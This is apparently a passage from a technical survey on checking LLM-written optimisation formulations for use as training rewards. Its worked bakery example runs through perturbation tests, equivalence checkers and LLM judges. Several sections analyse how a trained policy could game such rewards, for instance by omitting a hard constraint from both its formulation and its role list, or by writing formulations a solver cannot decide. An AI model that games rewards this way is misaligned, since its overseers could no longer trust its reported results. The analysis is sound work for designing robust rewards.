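| Model | Shown instance solved | All instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% (18) | 60.9% (14) |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 78.3% (18) | 60.9% (14) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.6% (16) | 47.8% (11) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.6% (16) | 47.8% (11) |

Of the programs that solved the shown instance, 22% from the first two models and 31% from the other two failed on at least one hidden instance. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost only two problems. All the models tested did worse on the full set, but there were too few problems for the differences between models to mean much.

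Michailidis and colleagues attribute the drop partly to programs that fix the size of an array or the range of a variable to suit the example, so these failure rates don't measure how often programs match by coincidence. Such a program can correctly formulate the instance it was shown and still fail on others. It would deserve reward if the task asked only about that instance, but not if the task asked for a reusable program.

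A correct program can also fail because it is slow. The standard time limit was ten seconds, and the reference models solved every chosen instance in under five. In a later experiment, the team allowed 30 minutes, sampled ten programs per problem and had the language model check and revise the selected one. Some programs still solved the shown instance but failed on all the hidden ones. With the two Python-based modelling libraries, slowness explains little of the drop, because most of these failures were incorrect solutions or models with no solution.

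Some reference models in the earlier version of the benchmark also caused errors because they contained symmetry-breaking constraints, which made them too strict. For instance, if two machines are identical, a modeller may require the first to do at least as much work as the second, which speeds up the search without changing the optimal value. But an equally good solution with the machines' workloads swapped would then fail the check. The team corrected these models by hand.

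### Moving the same numbers into files

Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MiniOpt*, describe an evaluation that sounds similar. They took OptiBench, moved the numbers in its tables into separate data files, and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The language model first identifies the files and their columns, then writes a program that loads them. Accuracy fell for every model:

| Model | Numbers in the text | Numbers in files | Change in points |
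|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.1% | 49.1% | −15.0 |
| MiniOpt, 3B | 55.2% | 38.4% | −16.9 |
| LLMOPT, 14B | 55.8% | 25.6% | −30.2 |
| Step-Opt, 7B | 48.8% | 28.9% | −19.8 |
| Step-Opt, 3B | 40.0% | 16.4% | −23.6 |

This tests whether a model can use external data, which checking several instances requires. But each problem still has only one set of numbers, so a formulation that omits a non-binding constraint matches the correct objective value as easily as before.

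MiniOpt solved 159 problems in their original form but failed on them when the numbers were in files. In 57.9% of these cases, the program contained the right commands for loading data, but the formulations often used invented coefficients. Changing the numbers in the files would reveal this error even if the invented coefficients happened to give the right value the first time.

Zhao and colleagues argue that their training method teaches the structure of optimisation problems instead of particular numbers. MiniOpt lost less accuracy than the other specialised models, but those models also differ from it in training data and, in some cases, size. MiniOpt's reward doesn't test structure beyond the presence of headings. A rollout earns 1 point for format, 0.2 for each of five headings such as "Constraints", and 2 for matching a single stored value, so the bakery formulation without the demand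 limit would earn all 4 points.

Separating data from text also helps multi-instance checks, because the hidden instances can be much larger than would fit in a prompt. The 3-billion-parameter MiniOpt solved one industrial problem, with its data in files, that had 1,620 binary variables and 3,285 constraints.

### Looking for missing constraints without a label

A reference model is often the hardest part to obtain, so several teams test how a formulation responds to new data without knowing the correct values. ReLoop looks for numbers that seem to have no effect. A language model reads the problem, lists the constraints and objective terms it should contain, and notes which number governs each one. The system then changes that number drastically and solves the formulation again. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, for example, or a demand by 100. If z is the original objective value and z′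 the new one, it calculates

r = |z′ − z| / |z|.

A change below 5% suggests that the component is missing and triggers a repair. The system records changes between 5% and 30% as uncertain and takes no action. Larger changes and infeasible results count as evidence that the component is present.

Extreme data can reveal omissions that ordinary instances don't. If ReLoop treats the bakery's limit of five trays of bread as a capacity, it reduces the limit to 0.005 trays. The correct formulation's objective value then falls by 18% to 9.01, which ReLoop classes as uncertain. The formulation without the limit still returns 11, so ReLoop correctly flags it.

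But the result depends on how the language model classifies the number. "Customers will buy at most 5 trays" could easily count as a demand, and ReLoop would then raise the limit to 500. Neither formulation's value would change, so ReLoop would flag both. The test can't single out the invented constraint x ≥ y, because it checks only for missing components. When ReLoop changes the bread limit, a formulation with x ≥ y gives the same result as the correct one under either classification.

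Lian and colleagues use the flags to repair programs. On MAMO's ComplexLP problems, the perturbation tests and repairs raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making two correct ones wrong. On the harder retail benchmark, strict accuracy stayed at 31.1%, although every program ran and returned a feasible solution. Many of the remaining formulations had the wrong overall structure but still responded plausibly when a number changed.

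These scores may understate what the tests detect. ReLoop undoes any repair that shifts the objective value by more than 4%, which protects correct programs but also discards correct repairs of larger mistakes. Repairing a wrong formulation whose objective value happens to be right also can't raise accuracy, because it was already counted as correct.

Invented constraints need a different test. For each constraint in a formulation, *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) has the solver find one plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that violates it. All three plans must satisfy the other constraints. A language model then reads the original problem and decides whether each plan is allowed. For the bakery formulation with x ≥ y, the violating plan would have slightly more bread than cakes. The language model should accept that plan, revealing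 that the constraint was invented. Because these queries are based on the constraints in the formulation, they cannot directly test for an omitted one.

### Tests derived from optimisation theory

Li and Hai replace the 5% threshold with tests that every correct formulation passes. Each number in the problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a profit, and theory limits how the optimum can change when that number changes. Three of the tests work as follows.

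Raising a capacity only adds feasible plans, so if it makes the optimum worse or leaves no feasible plan, the formulation must be wrong. Suppose a rollout writes the oven limit as an equality, x + y = 4, instead of x + y ≤ 4. With four hours of oven time, it still returns the correct optimum of 11. With nine hours, the equality requires exactly nine trays, but the flour and demand limits allow only eight, so the solver finds no feasible plan.

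**Crushing a limit.** This test sets a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very high value. It applies only if the change makes the reference model infeasible. Suppose the bakery has promised two trays of bread to a school. If demand falls to zero, no plan can satisfy both the promise and the demand limit. A formulation that omits the demand limit still has a feasible plan, which reveals the omission. Without the promise, the bakery could bake nothing, so the test would not apply.

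An exchange test swaps all the numbers of two products that play the same part in a problem, which should leave the optimum unchanged. After a swap, cakes earn 2 with a limit of five trays and bread earns 3 with a limit of three. The correct formulation still returns 11, from one tray of cakes and three of bread. The formulation without the bread limit returns 12, and the one with x ≥ y returns 10. The test therefore exposes both wrong formulations with the oven hours left at four, provided a reference model establishes that the two products are interchangeable.

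*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) applies a related idea to programs that plan for one party in a larger system. A coordinator sends price signals, and the test checks that the quantity a program proposes doesn't fall when the signal rewards a higher one. Together, this test, code checks and repeated repairs raised the share of correct objective values in 40 test scenarios from 66.0% to 93.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the price test's contribution.

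### False alarms and missed errors

Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations of NL4OPT problems, while their version of ReLoop's threshold rule flagged 54.9%, mainly because many correct constraints are slack. If a warehouse has thousands of times the space it needs, dividing the capacity by 1,000 changes nothing. They prove that no threshold avoids this problem except zero, which never flags anything.

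The experiment tested only ReLoop's detection rule, without the repair guards that limit the damage from false alarms. It also used formulations that the threshold rule was not designed for, although the rule was given exact information about which number belonged to which constraint.

For deliberately damaged formulations, the share that each method flagged was:

| Error | Theory-based tests, with a reference model | Theory-based tests, without one | Threshold rule |
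|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising and minimising confused | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Limit replaced by a fixed constant | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Term omitted from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Coefficient replaced by a fixed constant | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
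| Coefficients of two activities swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| None (correct formulation) | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The threshold rule catches more errors partly because it flags so many formulations. When a reference model was available, the theory-based tests caught 40.4% of the damaged formulations that still returned the correct value, all of which an ordinary value check misses.

The tests depend entirely on the reference model to detect omitted constraints. They caught every omission where, according to the reference model, sharply tightening the limit must make the problem infeasible. Without a reference model, they can only use the structure of the formulation they are testing. If that formulation omits the bread limit, cakes and bread no longer look interchangeable, so the exchange test doesn't run.

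Unit errors are hard to detect even with a reference model. An error that multiplies one number by ten usually changes the size of a response but not its direction. Exchange tests caught this error in 38.8% of cases and accounted for almost all of its detections.

If a reliable reference model exists, it's better to compare objective values with it directly. The reference model passes any test that changes only the data, so if a faulty formulation fails such a test, their values must differ on at least one of the test's instances. Direct comparison on those instances would therefore catch every error the test catches, and possibly more. The theory is still useful for choosing instances, since drastically reducing limits or swapping numbers reveals errors that small random changes would miss.

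### What would false alarms do in training?

Lian et al., Xu et al. and Abdul Rahman et al. use their tests to repair programs or choose between them, and Li and Hai use theirs to choose between programs and audit them. None of the four papers uses its tests as a training reward. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for small problems, because Li and Hai's full set of tests takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation.

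False alarms are a bigger obstacle. When Li and Hai chose among eight candidates for each of MAMO's easy problems, a majority vote on the objective value was right 43.6% of the time. Discarding candidates that failed the threshold rule before voting reduced this to 29.8%. With the filter, the vote failed on 99 problems that the plain vote had solved and solved only ten that the plain vote had missed.

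In training, a false alarm withholds reward from a correct formulation. Youden's J, the share of correct outputs that are rewarded minus the share of wrong outputs that are rewarded, gives a first estimate of the effect. On a panel of 132 altered and 60 correct formulations, J would be 0.48 for the theory-based tests and 0.22 for the threshold rule if every formulation that passed were rewarded. Both values are positive, so according to the theory of Rad and colleagues, a policy should still improve if the errors are random.

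But these errors are systematic. Suppose the bakery also has a storeroom for 10,000 trays. The threshold rule reduces this to 10, which doesn't change the optimal profit, so it flags every correct formulation. Now suppose some rollouts misread the capacity as a tenth of its value. They still return 11 on the original instance, but under the test their capacity falls to one tray and their profit to 3, so they pass. If a group contains six correct rollouts and two with this mistake, and reward requires both a value match and a pass, the correct ones get advantages of −0.58 and the wrong ones +1.73. The false alarm acts like a wrong label that the policy's rollouts can match, and it recurs whenever the problem comes up.

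Li and Hai's tests avoid this only if every number is assigned the right role. In their experiment with Qwen's outputs, a language model assigned the roles, sometimes wrongly, which is why only 36 of the 155 flagged matches were wrong formulations. A more cautious version skips certain tests when the assigned role disagrees with how the formulation uses the number. It cut the 155 flags to 13, so it missed at least 23 of the 36 wrong formulations.

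Letting the policy assign the roles itself would give it a new way to game the reward. It could leave a difficult constraint out of both its formulation and its list of roles, and then no test would cover that constraint. The roles would have to come from outside the policy, and someone would have to check them once for each practice problem before training starts.

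## Can the whole formulation be compared with a reference?

Constraint injection tests a formulation on a few chosen plans, and re-solving tests it on a few chosen sets of data. Both work best with a reference model, and a pipeline that has one could instead compare the whole formulation with the reference. But a problem has many correct formulations, so the pipeline first needs a definition of when two formulations represent the same problem.

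### Four meanings of "the same"

Two formulations can have the same objective value, the same optimal plans, or the same feasible set and the same ranking of the plans in it. They can also have the same structure, meaning that renaming and reordering the variables and constraints of one produces the other.

Suppose a rollout adds x ≤ 4 to the bakery problem because the oven is free for only four hours. The new constraint is redundant, since the flour limit already keeps x at 3 or below. It excludes no plan and changes no profit, so the problem is the same, but the formulation now has four stated limits instead of three. With four oven hours, this and other changes compare with the original as follows:

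| Change | Objective value | Optimal plan | Feasible set and preferences | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed, constraints reordered | same | same | same | same |
| x ≤ 4 added | same | same | same | different |
| Profit counted in tenths | different | same | same | different |
| x ≥ y added | same | same | different | different |
| Cakes and bread swapped throughout | same | different | different | same |
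| Bread limit omitted | same | same | same | different |

The feasible set and the preferences both matter, because two formulations can share a feasible set while one maximises and the other minimises, as Zhu and Xu (2026) point out in *ModelEquivBench*. Agreement on both is the closest of the four to what a reward should measure, because the two formulations then allow the same plans and rank them the same way.

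The last row shows a limit of this definition. With four oven hours, the bread limit and x ≤ 4 are both redundant, so comparing feasible sets on that instance can't show that one constraint matters and the other doesn't. With six hours, the plan (0, 6) distinguishes the two formulations, as it does in constraint injection. An exact comparison therefore needs well-chosen instances, unless it covers all possible data. *FLARE* (2026) attempts to cover all possible data by having a language model help prove the equivalence as a theorem.

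### Matching the structure

*ORGEval* uses the strictest of the four definitions, identical structure. (SIRL's vote on labels also compares structure, but much more crudely, by counting integer and binary variables.) *ORGEval* turns each formulation, with its numbers filled in, into a graph with one node per variable and one per constraint. A variable's node records its objective coefficient and whether it must be a whole number. A constraint's node records its limit and its type (≤, ≥ or =). An edge joins each variable to each constraint that contains it, and is labelled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Leaving aside x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, the bakery's graph has two variable nodes, three constraint nodes and four edges.

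ORGEval compares two graphs with the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. Every node starts with a colour that represents its data. In each round, the test gives each node a new colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. Finally, it counts the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs have different structures. The bakery formulation with x ≤ 4 has an extra node, so it fails the test immediately.

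Equal counts don't always prove identical structure. Suppose a firm wants to accept as many of six jobs as possible, and each job clashes with two others. The firm can accept three jobs if the clashes form one ring of six, but only two if they form two separate triangles. Yet the colour counts are the same in both graphs, because each job is linked to two clashes and each clash to two jobs, so all the jobs get one colour and all the clashes another.

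ORGEval therefore adds a condition called symmetric decomposability. Once the nodes with unique colours are set aside, the rest must divide into groups with no edges between groups, and each group must contain every remaining colour exactly once. Two identical bakeries in one formulation satisfy this condition because each forms its own group. The ring of jobs does not, because a group could contain only one job and one clash, and edges would connect it to other groups.

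If both graphs meet the condition, equal colour counts guarantee identical structure. A later version of the paper, *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, gives the same guarantee. If the counts match but the condition fails, the procedure returns "not equivalent". With the ring of jobs as the reference model, it would return this result even for an exact copy, so a training pipeline would have to discard such references. This may rarely be necessary, since all 394 problems in Bench4Opt, the collection released with ORGEval, meet the condition.

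ORGEval needs no solver, which makes it fast on hard problems. On 75 problems from MIPLIB, a library of integer programs, it took an average of 0.2 seconds for the easy ones and 32 seconds for the unsolved ones. For every formulation tested, it also gave the same result on all five random sets of data. Comparing objective values was impossible for more than 60% of these formulations, because the random data made them infeasible. ORGEval's consistency doesn't show that its results are correct, though, since a test that always rejects formulations with a redundant constraint would also be consistent.

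ORGEval rejects many correct formulations if "correct" means stating the same problem. For example, it would reject a bakery formulation that adds a variable for total trays, doubles both sides of the oven limit, or writes that limit as x + y + s = 4, where s ≥ 0 is the unused oven time. The last rejection is deliberate, because *ORGEval* treats adding slack variables like s as changing the direct physical meaning of the description, and therefore as producing a different formulation.

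Zhu and Xu measured some of these refusals. They had three language models write programs for 173 Bench4Opt problems, each described in two ways, and used exact arithmetic to prove which formulations had the same feasible set as the reference. Their own implementation of ORGEval's test then refused about a fifth of the proven matches:

| Model | Feasible set proved equal | Refused by the structural test |
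|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 108 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84 | 18 |

Some of these rejections may be right, because a formulation can have the correct feasible set and a wrong objective. In at least one case, though, the preferences and optimal plans matched too. The share rejected could be higher among all correct formulations, because a structural test always rejects formulations with additional variables, and the study did not determine whether their feasible sets were correct.

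ORGEval can also accept a wrong formulation. Its graph contains no names, so ORGEval would accept the bakery formulation that swaps cakes and bread throughout.

### Translating one model's plan into another's variables

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) allows the two formulations to use different variables. A language model reads a description of each variable and expresses the reference model's variables as weighted sums of the new ones. A solver finds an optimal plan for the new formulation, and the weighted sums convert that plan into the reference model's variables. The formulation passes if the converted plan satisfies the reference model's constraints and reaches that model's optimal value.

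Suppose a rollout uses x for the number of trays of cakes and t for the total number of trays, and maximises x + 2t. The solver returns x = 3 and t = 4, which the mapping y = t − x translates to (3, 1), a feasible plan that earns 11. A formulation that measures profit in tenths of a unit also passes, because the reference model calculates the profit of the translated plan.

This check reduces withheld reward, but it catches few coincidental matches because it examines only one optimal plan on one instance. The bakery formulation with x ≥ y returns (3, 1), so it passes. EquivaMap does catch a formulation whose objective value is right but whose plan breaks one of the reference model's constraints.

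Zhai and colleagues tested the method on pairs of formulations built from NLP4LP, using GPT-4 to propose the mappings. The method accepted a pair if any of three attempts succeeded. It correctly classified all 1,211 equivalent and all 631 non-equivalent pairs. A Weisfeiler-Lehman test rejected every equivalent pair.

The non-equivalent pairs were easy to tell apart, however. Most paired unrelated problems, and the other 173 came from deleting constraints that were binding at the optimum. A plain value check caught all 173 deletions, so the experiment doesn't show whether EquivaMap detects a missing non-binding constraint.

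EquivaMap did less well in a later test. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) ran its released code with several newer language models on 2,178 pairs and found it right on 88.8%. It accepted only 166 of 243 pairs that differed in the scale of the objective, mainly because the language models proposed wrong or incomplete mappings. If EquivaMap were used as a reward, each such error would mark a correct formulation as wrong.

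### Searching for a plan that separates two models

An exact comparison considers every plan. It relies on an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that none exist. Given formulations A and B in the same variables, the solver looks for three things:

- a plan that A allows and B forbids
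- a plan that B allows and A forbids
- two plans that A and B rank differently

If none of these exists, and at least one plan is feasible, the two formulations have the same feasible set and the same preferences. If the solver finds one of these, it returns the plan or pair of plans as evidence that the formulations differ.

For the bakery formulation with x ≥ y, the solver could return (0, 4), which the reference model allows and the rollout forbids. For the formulation with x ≤ 4, it would prove that no separating plan exists. If a rollout gave bread a profit of 1 instead of 2, the solver could return (2, 0) and (0, 4). The bread plan earns 8 in the reference model and 4 in the rollout, while the cake plan earns 6 in both, so the two models rank the plans differently. Constraint injection needs experts to prepare such plans in advance, whereas here the solver finds them.

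Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system, SOVER, combines this search with a mapping proposed by a language model. It correctly classified 2,173 of the 2,178 pairs, including 1,446 of the 1,449 equivalent ones. The logical check took an average of 0.03 seconds, but the whole procedure took 7.07 seconds because of the mapping. The team left out pairs with added redundant constraints, so the experiment did not test cases like the bakery's x ≤ 4, though the method should handle them.

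SOVER also caught 241 of 243 constraint deletions. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe the deleted constraints as inactive at the optimum, which conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' account of the same kind of pair, so the result is uncertain evidence about non-binding constraints. By design, however, the method catches any omission that adds a feasible plan on the instance tested.

For nonlinear problems, SOVER uses a different solver that works within a small numerical tolerance. SOVER classified 149 of 150 nonlinear pairs correctly, and the one error came from an incomplete mapping.

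### When a model agrees with its own code

A language model usually writes the mathematics before the code, and *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three searches to check whether the two describe the same problem. It handles linear formulations with real, whole-number or yes-or-no variables, one instance at a time. The method can in principle ignore auxiliary variables that appear only in the mathematics or only in the code, but the main comparison paired every variable by name and gave no verdict if a counterpart was missing.

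The team collected one output from each of six Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for each of 3,034 problems. The 18,204 outputs divided as follows:

| Mathematics and code | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to agree | 7,867 | 43.2% |
| Proved to differ | 1,905 | 10.5% |
| No verdict | 8,432 | 46.3% |

Most outputs that were not proved to agree with the reference were therefore not proved to differ from it either. The code was missing or did not run in 32.9% of all outputs, and the mathematics was unusable in 17.6%. The share proved to agree rose from 25.0% for the smallest model to 67.7% for the largest, while the share proved to differ fell from 33.2% to 3.4%.

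ReLoop, which changes numbers in a problem and checks how the program responds, flagged 181 of the 1,897 differing outputs on which it gave a result and passed the other 1,716 (90.5%). The pass rate is a poor measure of how many modelling errors ReLoop misses, because ReLoop tests only the program. If the written mathematics is wrong and the code is right, it should pass the output. The pass rate does show that a program can respond plausibly to new numbers and still encode a different problem from the mathematics beside it.

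The mathematics and code can agree with each other even when neither fits the problem text. A rollout that omits the bakery's flour limit from both is consistent and returns 12. In ORSMT's data, the mathematics and code agreed in 7,867 outputs, but only 4,588 of these (58%) returned the right objective value.

Repair improves agreement between the mathematics and the code much more than it improves correctness. ORSMT can regenerate the code from the mathematics, or the mathematics from the code, which produces agreement almost automatically. The full repair procedure, which also asks a language model for revisions, raised agreement from 43.2% to 88.2%, but raised the share of outputs with the right value only from 27.1% to 40.2%.

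A reward for internal agreement would therefore be easy to game. The policy could omit a difficult constraint from both the mathematics and the code, or copy a very simple formulation from one to the other. Comparing the code with a trusted reference model would prevent this, and the same three searches could be used for the comparison.

### Would these comparisons work as rewards?

Each method in the table below would need a reference model for every practice problem. The times come from different experiments and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

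| Method | Time per comparison | Correct formulations it may refuse | Wrong formulations it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORGEval | 0.2 to 32 seconds on MIPLIB problems | Those with redundant constraints, extra variables or other units | Those with two products swapped throughout |
| EquivaMap | 2.6 seconds | Those with a faulty mapping | Those whose optimal plan is also optimal in the reference model |
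| SOVER | 7.1 seconds, of which 0.03 for the logical check | Those with a faulty mapping or symmetry-breaking constraints | Those that differ only on other instances |
| ORSMT's searches, with a reference model | About 0.6 seconds (median) | Those with unmatched names or symmetry-breaking constraints | Those that differ only on other instances |

The mapping takes most of the time. Training on 3,000 problems with eight rollouts each, as Guan and colleagues did, produces 24,000 formulations. SOVER's logical checks would take about 12 minutes if run on them one after another, and its full procedure would take about 47 hours. Prescribing variable names would save most of that time, but it would restrict the policy's choice of variables, as constraint injection does.

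An exact comparison also needs a more accurate reference model than a value check does. If the bakery's reference model omitted the bread limit, its labels of 11 at four oven hours and 15 at six would still be right, so a value check would reward correct rollouts. An exact comparison would reject every correct rollout and accept those with the same omission.

Ambiguous problem texts cause a similar difficulty. The bakery text doesn't make clear whether half a tray is possible. The solver returns 11 under both readings, but their feasible sets differ, so an exact comparison would withhold reward from one of them. Accepting a match with any of several reference models would help, but experts would first have to list the reasonable readings.

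Structural comparison can withhold reward from a correct formulation even when the text is clear. If all eight rollouts for the bakery are correct but four include the redundant x ≤ 4, a reward based on ORGEval gives those four an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The policy learns to imitate the reference's style. On a hard problem, it may get no reward if its correct solutions all use a different style.

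The checks can also fail to decide a case. ORSMT decided 94.6% of the 3,034 problems within ten seconds, but half of these problems had at most four constraints. It decided four of the 14 problems with at least 1,000 constraints. Zhu and Xu required proofs that others could recheck, and settled the feasible-set question for only 114 of GPT-5.4's 334 usable programs, with a limit of two minutes per program.

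If an undecided case earns no reward, the policy may avoid correct formulations that are large or unusual. If it earns full reward, the policy may learn to write formulations that the solver can't decide, for example by adding a needless nonlinear term. Falling back on the value match is less harmful, but it leaves the original weakness in place for the undecided formulations.

None of these studies trains a policy on the results of its comparisons. *ORGEval* mentions the computation that solver-based checks require as an obstacle to training, but only evaluates existing models. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to discard duplicate candidates during a search for formulations. When the solver can't decide whether two candidates are equivalent, the search keeps both, which makes it take somewhat longer. In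 training, treating undecided pairs as different would withhold reward from correct formulations.

A first training experiment could keep the value match and run the exact comparison only on rollouts that pass it. The reference models could again come from OptMATH's generators, once someone had checked the descriptions for missing constraints. The experiment would need instances in which no required constraint is redundant, so the bakery problem could have six oven hours but not four.

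## Can a second language model judge the formulation?

Comparing whole formulations requires a trusted reference model for every practice problem, but a second language model needs only the problem text. To catch the bakery formulation without the bread limit, it would have to detect that the formulation omits a limit on demand given in the text.

A judge of this kind can also locate a mistake. When a rollout returns the wrong value, GRPO makes every token in that rollout less likely, including those that state a correct objective. A model that scores each reasoning step separately is called a process reward model.

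### A judge trained alongside the policy

Zhou and colleagues' StepORLM trains a policy and a judge in turns. The policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, first imitates 50,000 worked solutions written by GPT-4o. Each solution has nine steps, which include the variables, the objective, the constraints and the code. If several solutions to a problem pass the automatic checks, the team keeps the one with the best objective value. This is risky because leaving out a binding constraint improves the objective value. If a correct bakery solution returned 11 and one that omitted the flour limit returned 12, the team would keep the second if both passed the checks.

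Training then continues for three rounds on 13,000 problems that the policy didn't solve consistently. The policy writes four rollouts per problem, and a solver run determines whether each result is correct. The judge reads each rollout to the end before marking it, because some early mistakes only become apparent later. It then marks every step as correct or incorrect and adds a short explanation.

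The two verdicts combine in pairs of rollouts. If only one rollout has a correct result, it wins the pair with a weight of 1. Otherwise the rollout with the larger share of correct steps wins, and the weight w is the difference between the shares. The policy then minimises

−w · log σ(β[log π(a) − log π(b)]),

where π(a) and π(b) are the probabilities of the winning and losing rollouts, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. This is a weighted form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

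The judge can therefore never overrule the value check. Suppose one bakery rollout is correct, a second omits the bread limit but still returns 11, and two others omit the flour limit and return 12. The judge marks four of the second rollout's nine steps wrong, because the missing bread limit recurs in the summary, the final model and the code. The correct rollout beats the second with a weight of 4/9, or 0.44, but the second beats each of the other two with a weight of 1. If training uses every pair, the second rollout wins with a total weight of 2 and loses with 0.44, so the update probably reinforces the omission. If the other two rollouts had been correct, the second would have lost all three of its pairs.

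The judge's training is a further weakness. After each round, Zhou and colleagues retrain the judge on its own critiques, but only those that agree with the solver's outcome. When a wrong formulation happens to give the right objective value, this filter discards a critique that correctly objects to it and keeps one that overlooks the mistake. Retraining can therefore teach the judge to ignore the errors that the value check misses.

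*OR-PRM* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter for another step-level judge. The researchers' first version performed poorly, which they attributed to severe flaws in over 30% of the annotations in existing datasets. They then generated new solutions by tree search and kept a step's label only if the search and GPT-4o agreed on it. Using the resulting judge to choose among several outputs improved accuracy by up to 12.5 points. But if the search treats a path as correct when its final value is right, the filter would again remove examples where GPT-4o objects to a coincidental match.

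### What did the judge contribute?

StepORLM averaged 81.4% on seven test collections. The ablations changed one component at a time:

| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Ordinary DPO, without weights | 78.0% |
| Judge never retrained | 77.7% |
| No repeated rounds | 76.4% |
| No initial imitation | 64.6% |

None of these variants removes the judge, which would take a run whose pairs came only from the solver's outcomes. In the closest comparison, where the judge is never retrained, the average score falls by 3.7 points, but that average gives a collection of 18 problems as much weight as one of 545. The loss amounts to 28 problems out of 1,510, including 12 in MAMO's ComplexLP.

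Zhou and colleagues also used the judge after training, to pick the first acceptable output from up to four attempts:

| Method of selection | StepORLM | ORLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Majority vote | 83.5% | 65.9% |
| Solver execution | 84.5% | 69.9% |
| Judge before retraining | 83.2% | 68.7% |
| Judge after retraining | 85.6% | 75.0% |

Retraining clearly made the judge better at choosing outputs with the right value, even when another model produced them. On StepORLM's own outputs, however, it beat selection by solver execution by only 1.1 points.

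An outside comparison does not show a clear advantage for training with a judge. In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested StepORLM, which is trained with a judge, and SIRL, which is not, on the same cleaned versions of eight collections. StepORLM averaged 71.7% and SIRL 72.7%. Without OptMATH, where SIRL did much better, StepORLM would lead by 0.7 points. The two systems also have different base models and training data, so neither result isolates the effect of the judge.

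All these scores count value matches, so they don't measure whether the judge reduced coincidental ones. Zhou and colleagues offer case studies for that, including a ComplexLP problem about the cheapest bus tour of five cities. StepORLM included the rule against separate loops and the untrained Qwen3 left it out, yet both returned the correct value. The cheapest tour costs 158 and the cheapest pair of separate loops costs 161, so the omission doesn't change the optimal value. This is a good example of a coincidental match, but it compares two policies and doesn't test whether the judge would have caught the omission.

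In the other case, the judge did catch a missing loop rule. The policy's plan included one constraint for every group of cities, but the policy left these constraints out of the code and noted the omission in a comment. The judge also marked the variables and the objective as wrong, on the grounds that the policy should have chosen variables suited to a shorter version of the rule. But the original variables were valid, and for a five-city tour the program could have listed all 25 constraints. Because the judge put part of the blame on correct steps, this case weakens the argument that it assigns credit more precisely.

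*Beyond Verified Answers*, which shares three authors with StepORLM, does not need a separate judge. It finds the most common objective value among the rollouts, then compares the LP file of each rollout that has a different value with the LP file of one from the majority. The differences show whether to correct the variables, the objective, the constraints or the code. But rollouts in the majority are never corrected this way, so a bakery formulation without the bread limit would go uncorrected whenever 11 was the most common value.

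### MURKA's rule-based reward

*MURKA* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work between several language models, but its reward doesn't come from a judge. An Extractor lists the problem's sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. A second language model, called the Solver, turns the list into a program in the modelling language AMPL, which Gurobi then solves. A Checker compares the result with the problem and sends feedback if it finds infeasibility or a format error.

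Only the Extractor learns by reinforcement learning. Its GRPO reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Format** rewards the required tags in the right places and penalises surplus text.
- **Constraints** gives credit for a constraints section, and for each constraint that has a valid operator, uses defined variables or states non-negativity.
- **Semantics** gives credit for numbers and defined names in the objective and subtracts credit for undefined ones.
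- **Similarity** compares the variables and parameters with a stored list, using numerical representations of their meaning, and penalises a difference in number.

The abstract describes this reward as including "execution fidelity", but none of the four formulas depends on running a program or on the Checker's verdict. The constraint term gives x + y ≤ 4 and x + y ≥ 4 the same score, because both have a valid operator and defined variables. Adding the invented constraint x ≥ y to the bakery problem would increase this term, up to its cap. The reward can teach the Extractor to produce complete, well-organised lists, but it does little to measure whether the constraints are right.

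MURKA, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged 68.6% on eight test sets, compared with 71.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.4% for LLMOPT. Accuracy on NL4OPT fell from 93.5% to 55.8% without the constraint term and to 78.6% without the similarity term. Xie and colleagues never tested the system without its Checker. They built the training data by expanding a 20% sample of the test problems. They report complete separation between training and test data, but problems derived from the test set could still have inflated the scores.

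### How accurate are judges?

The best direct measurement comes from Li and Hai, who tested judges on 132 deliberately damaged formulations and 60 correct ones, all based on NL4OPT problems. Each judge saw the problem text and the formulation in a standard form, then answered "correct" or "incorrect":

| Judge | Damaged formulations caught (recall) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% (115) | 53.3% (32) |
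| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% (57) | 1.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one sample | 91.7% (121) | 20.0% (12) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, five votes | 93.2% (123) | 11.7% (7) |

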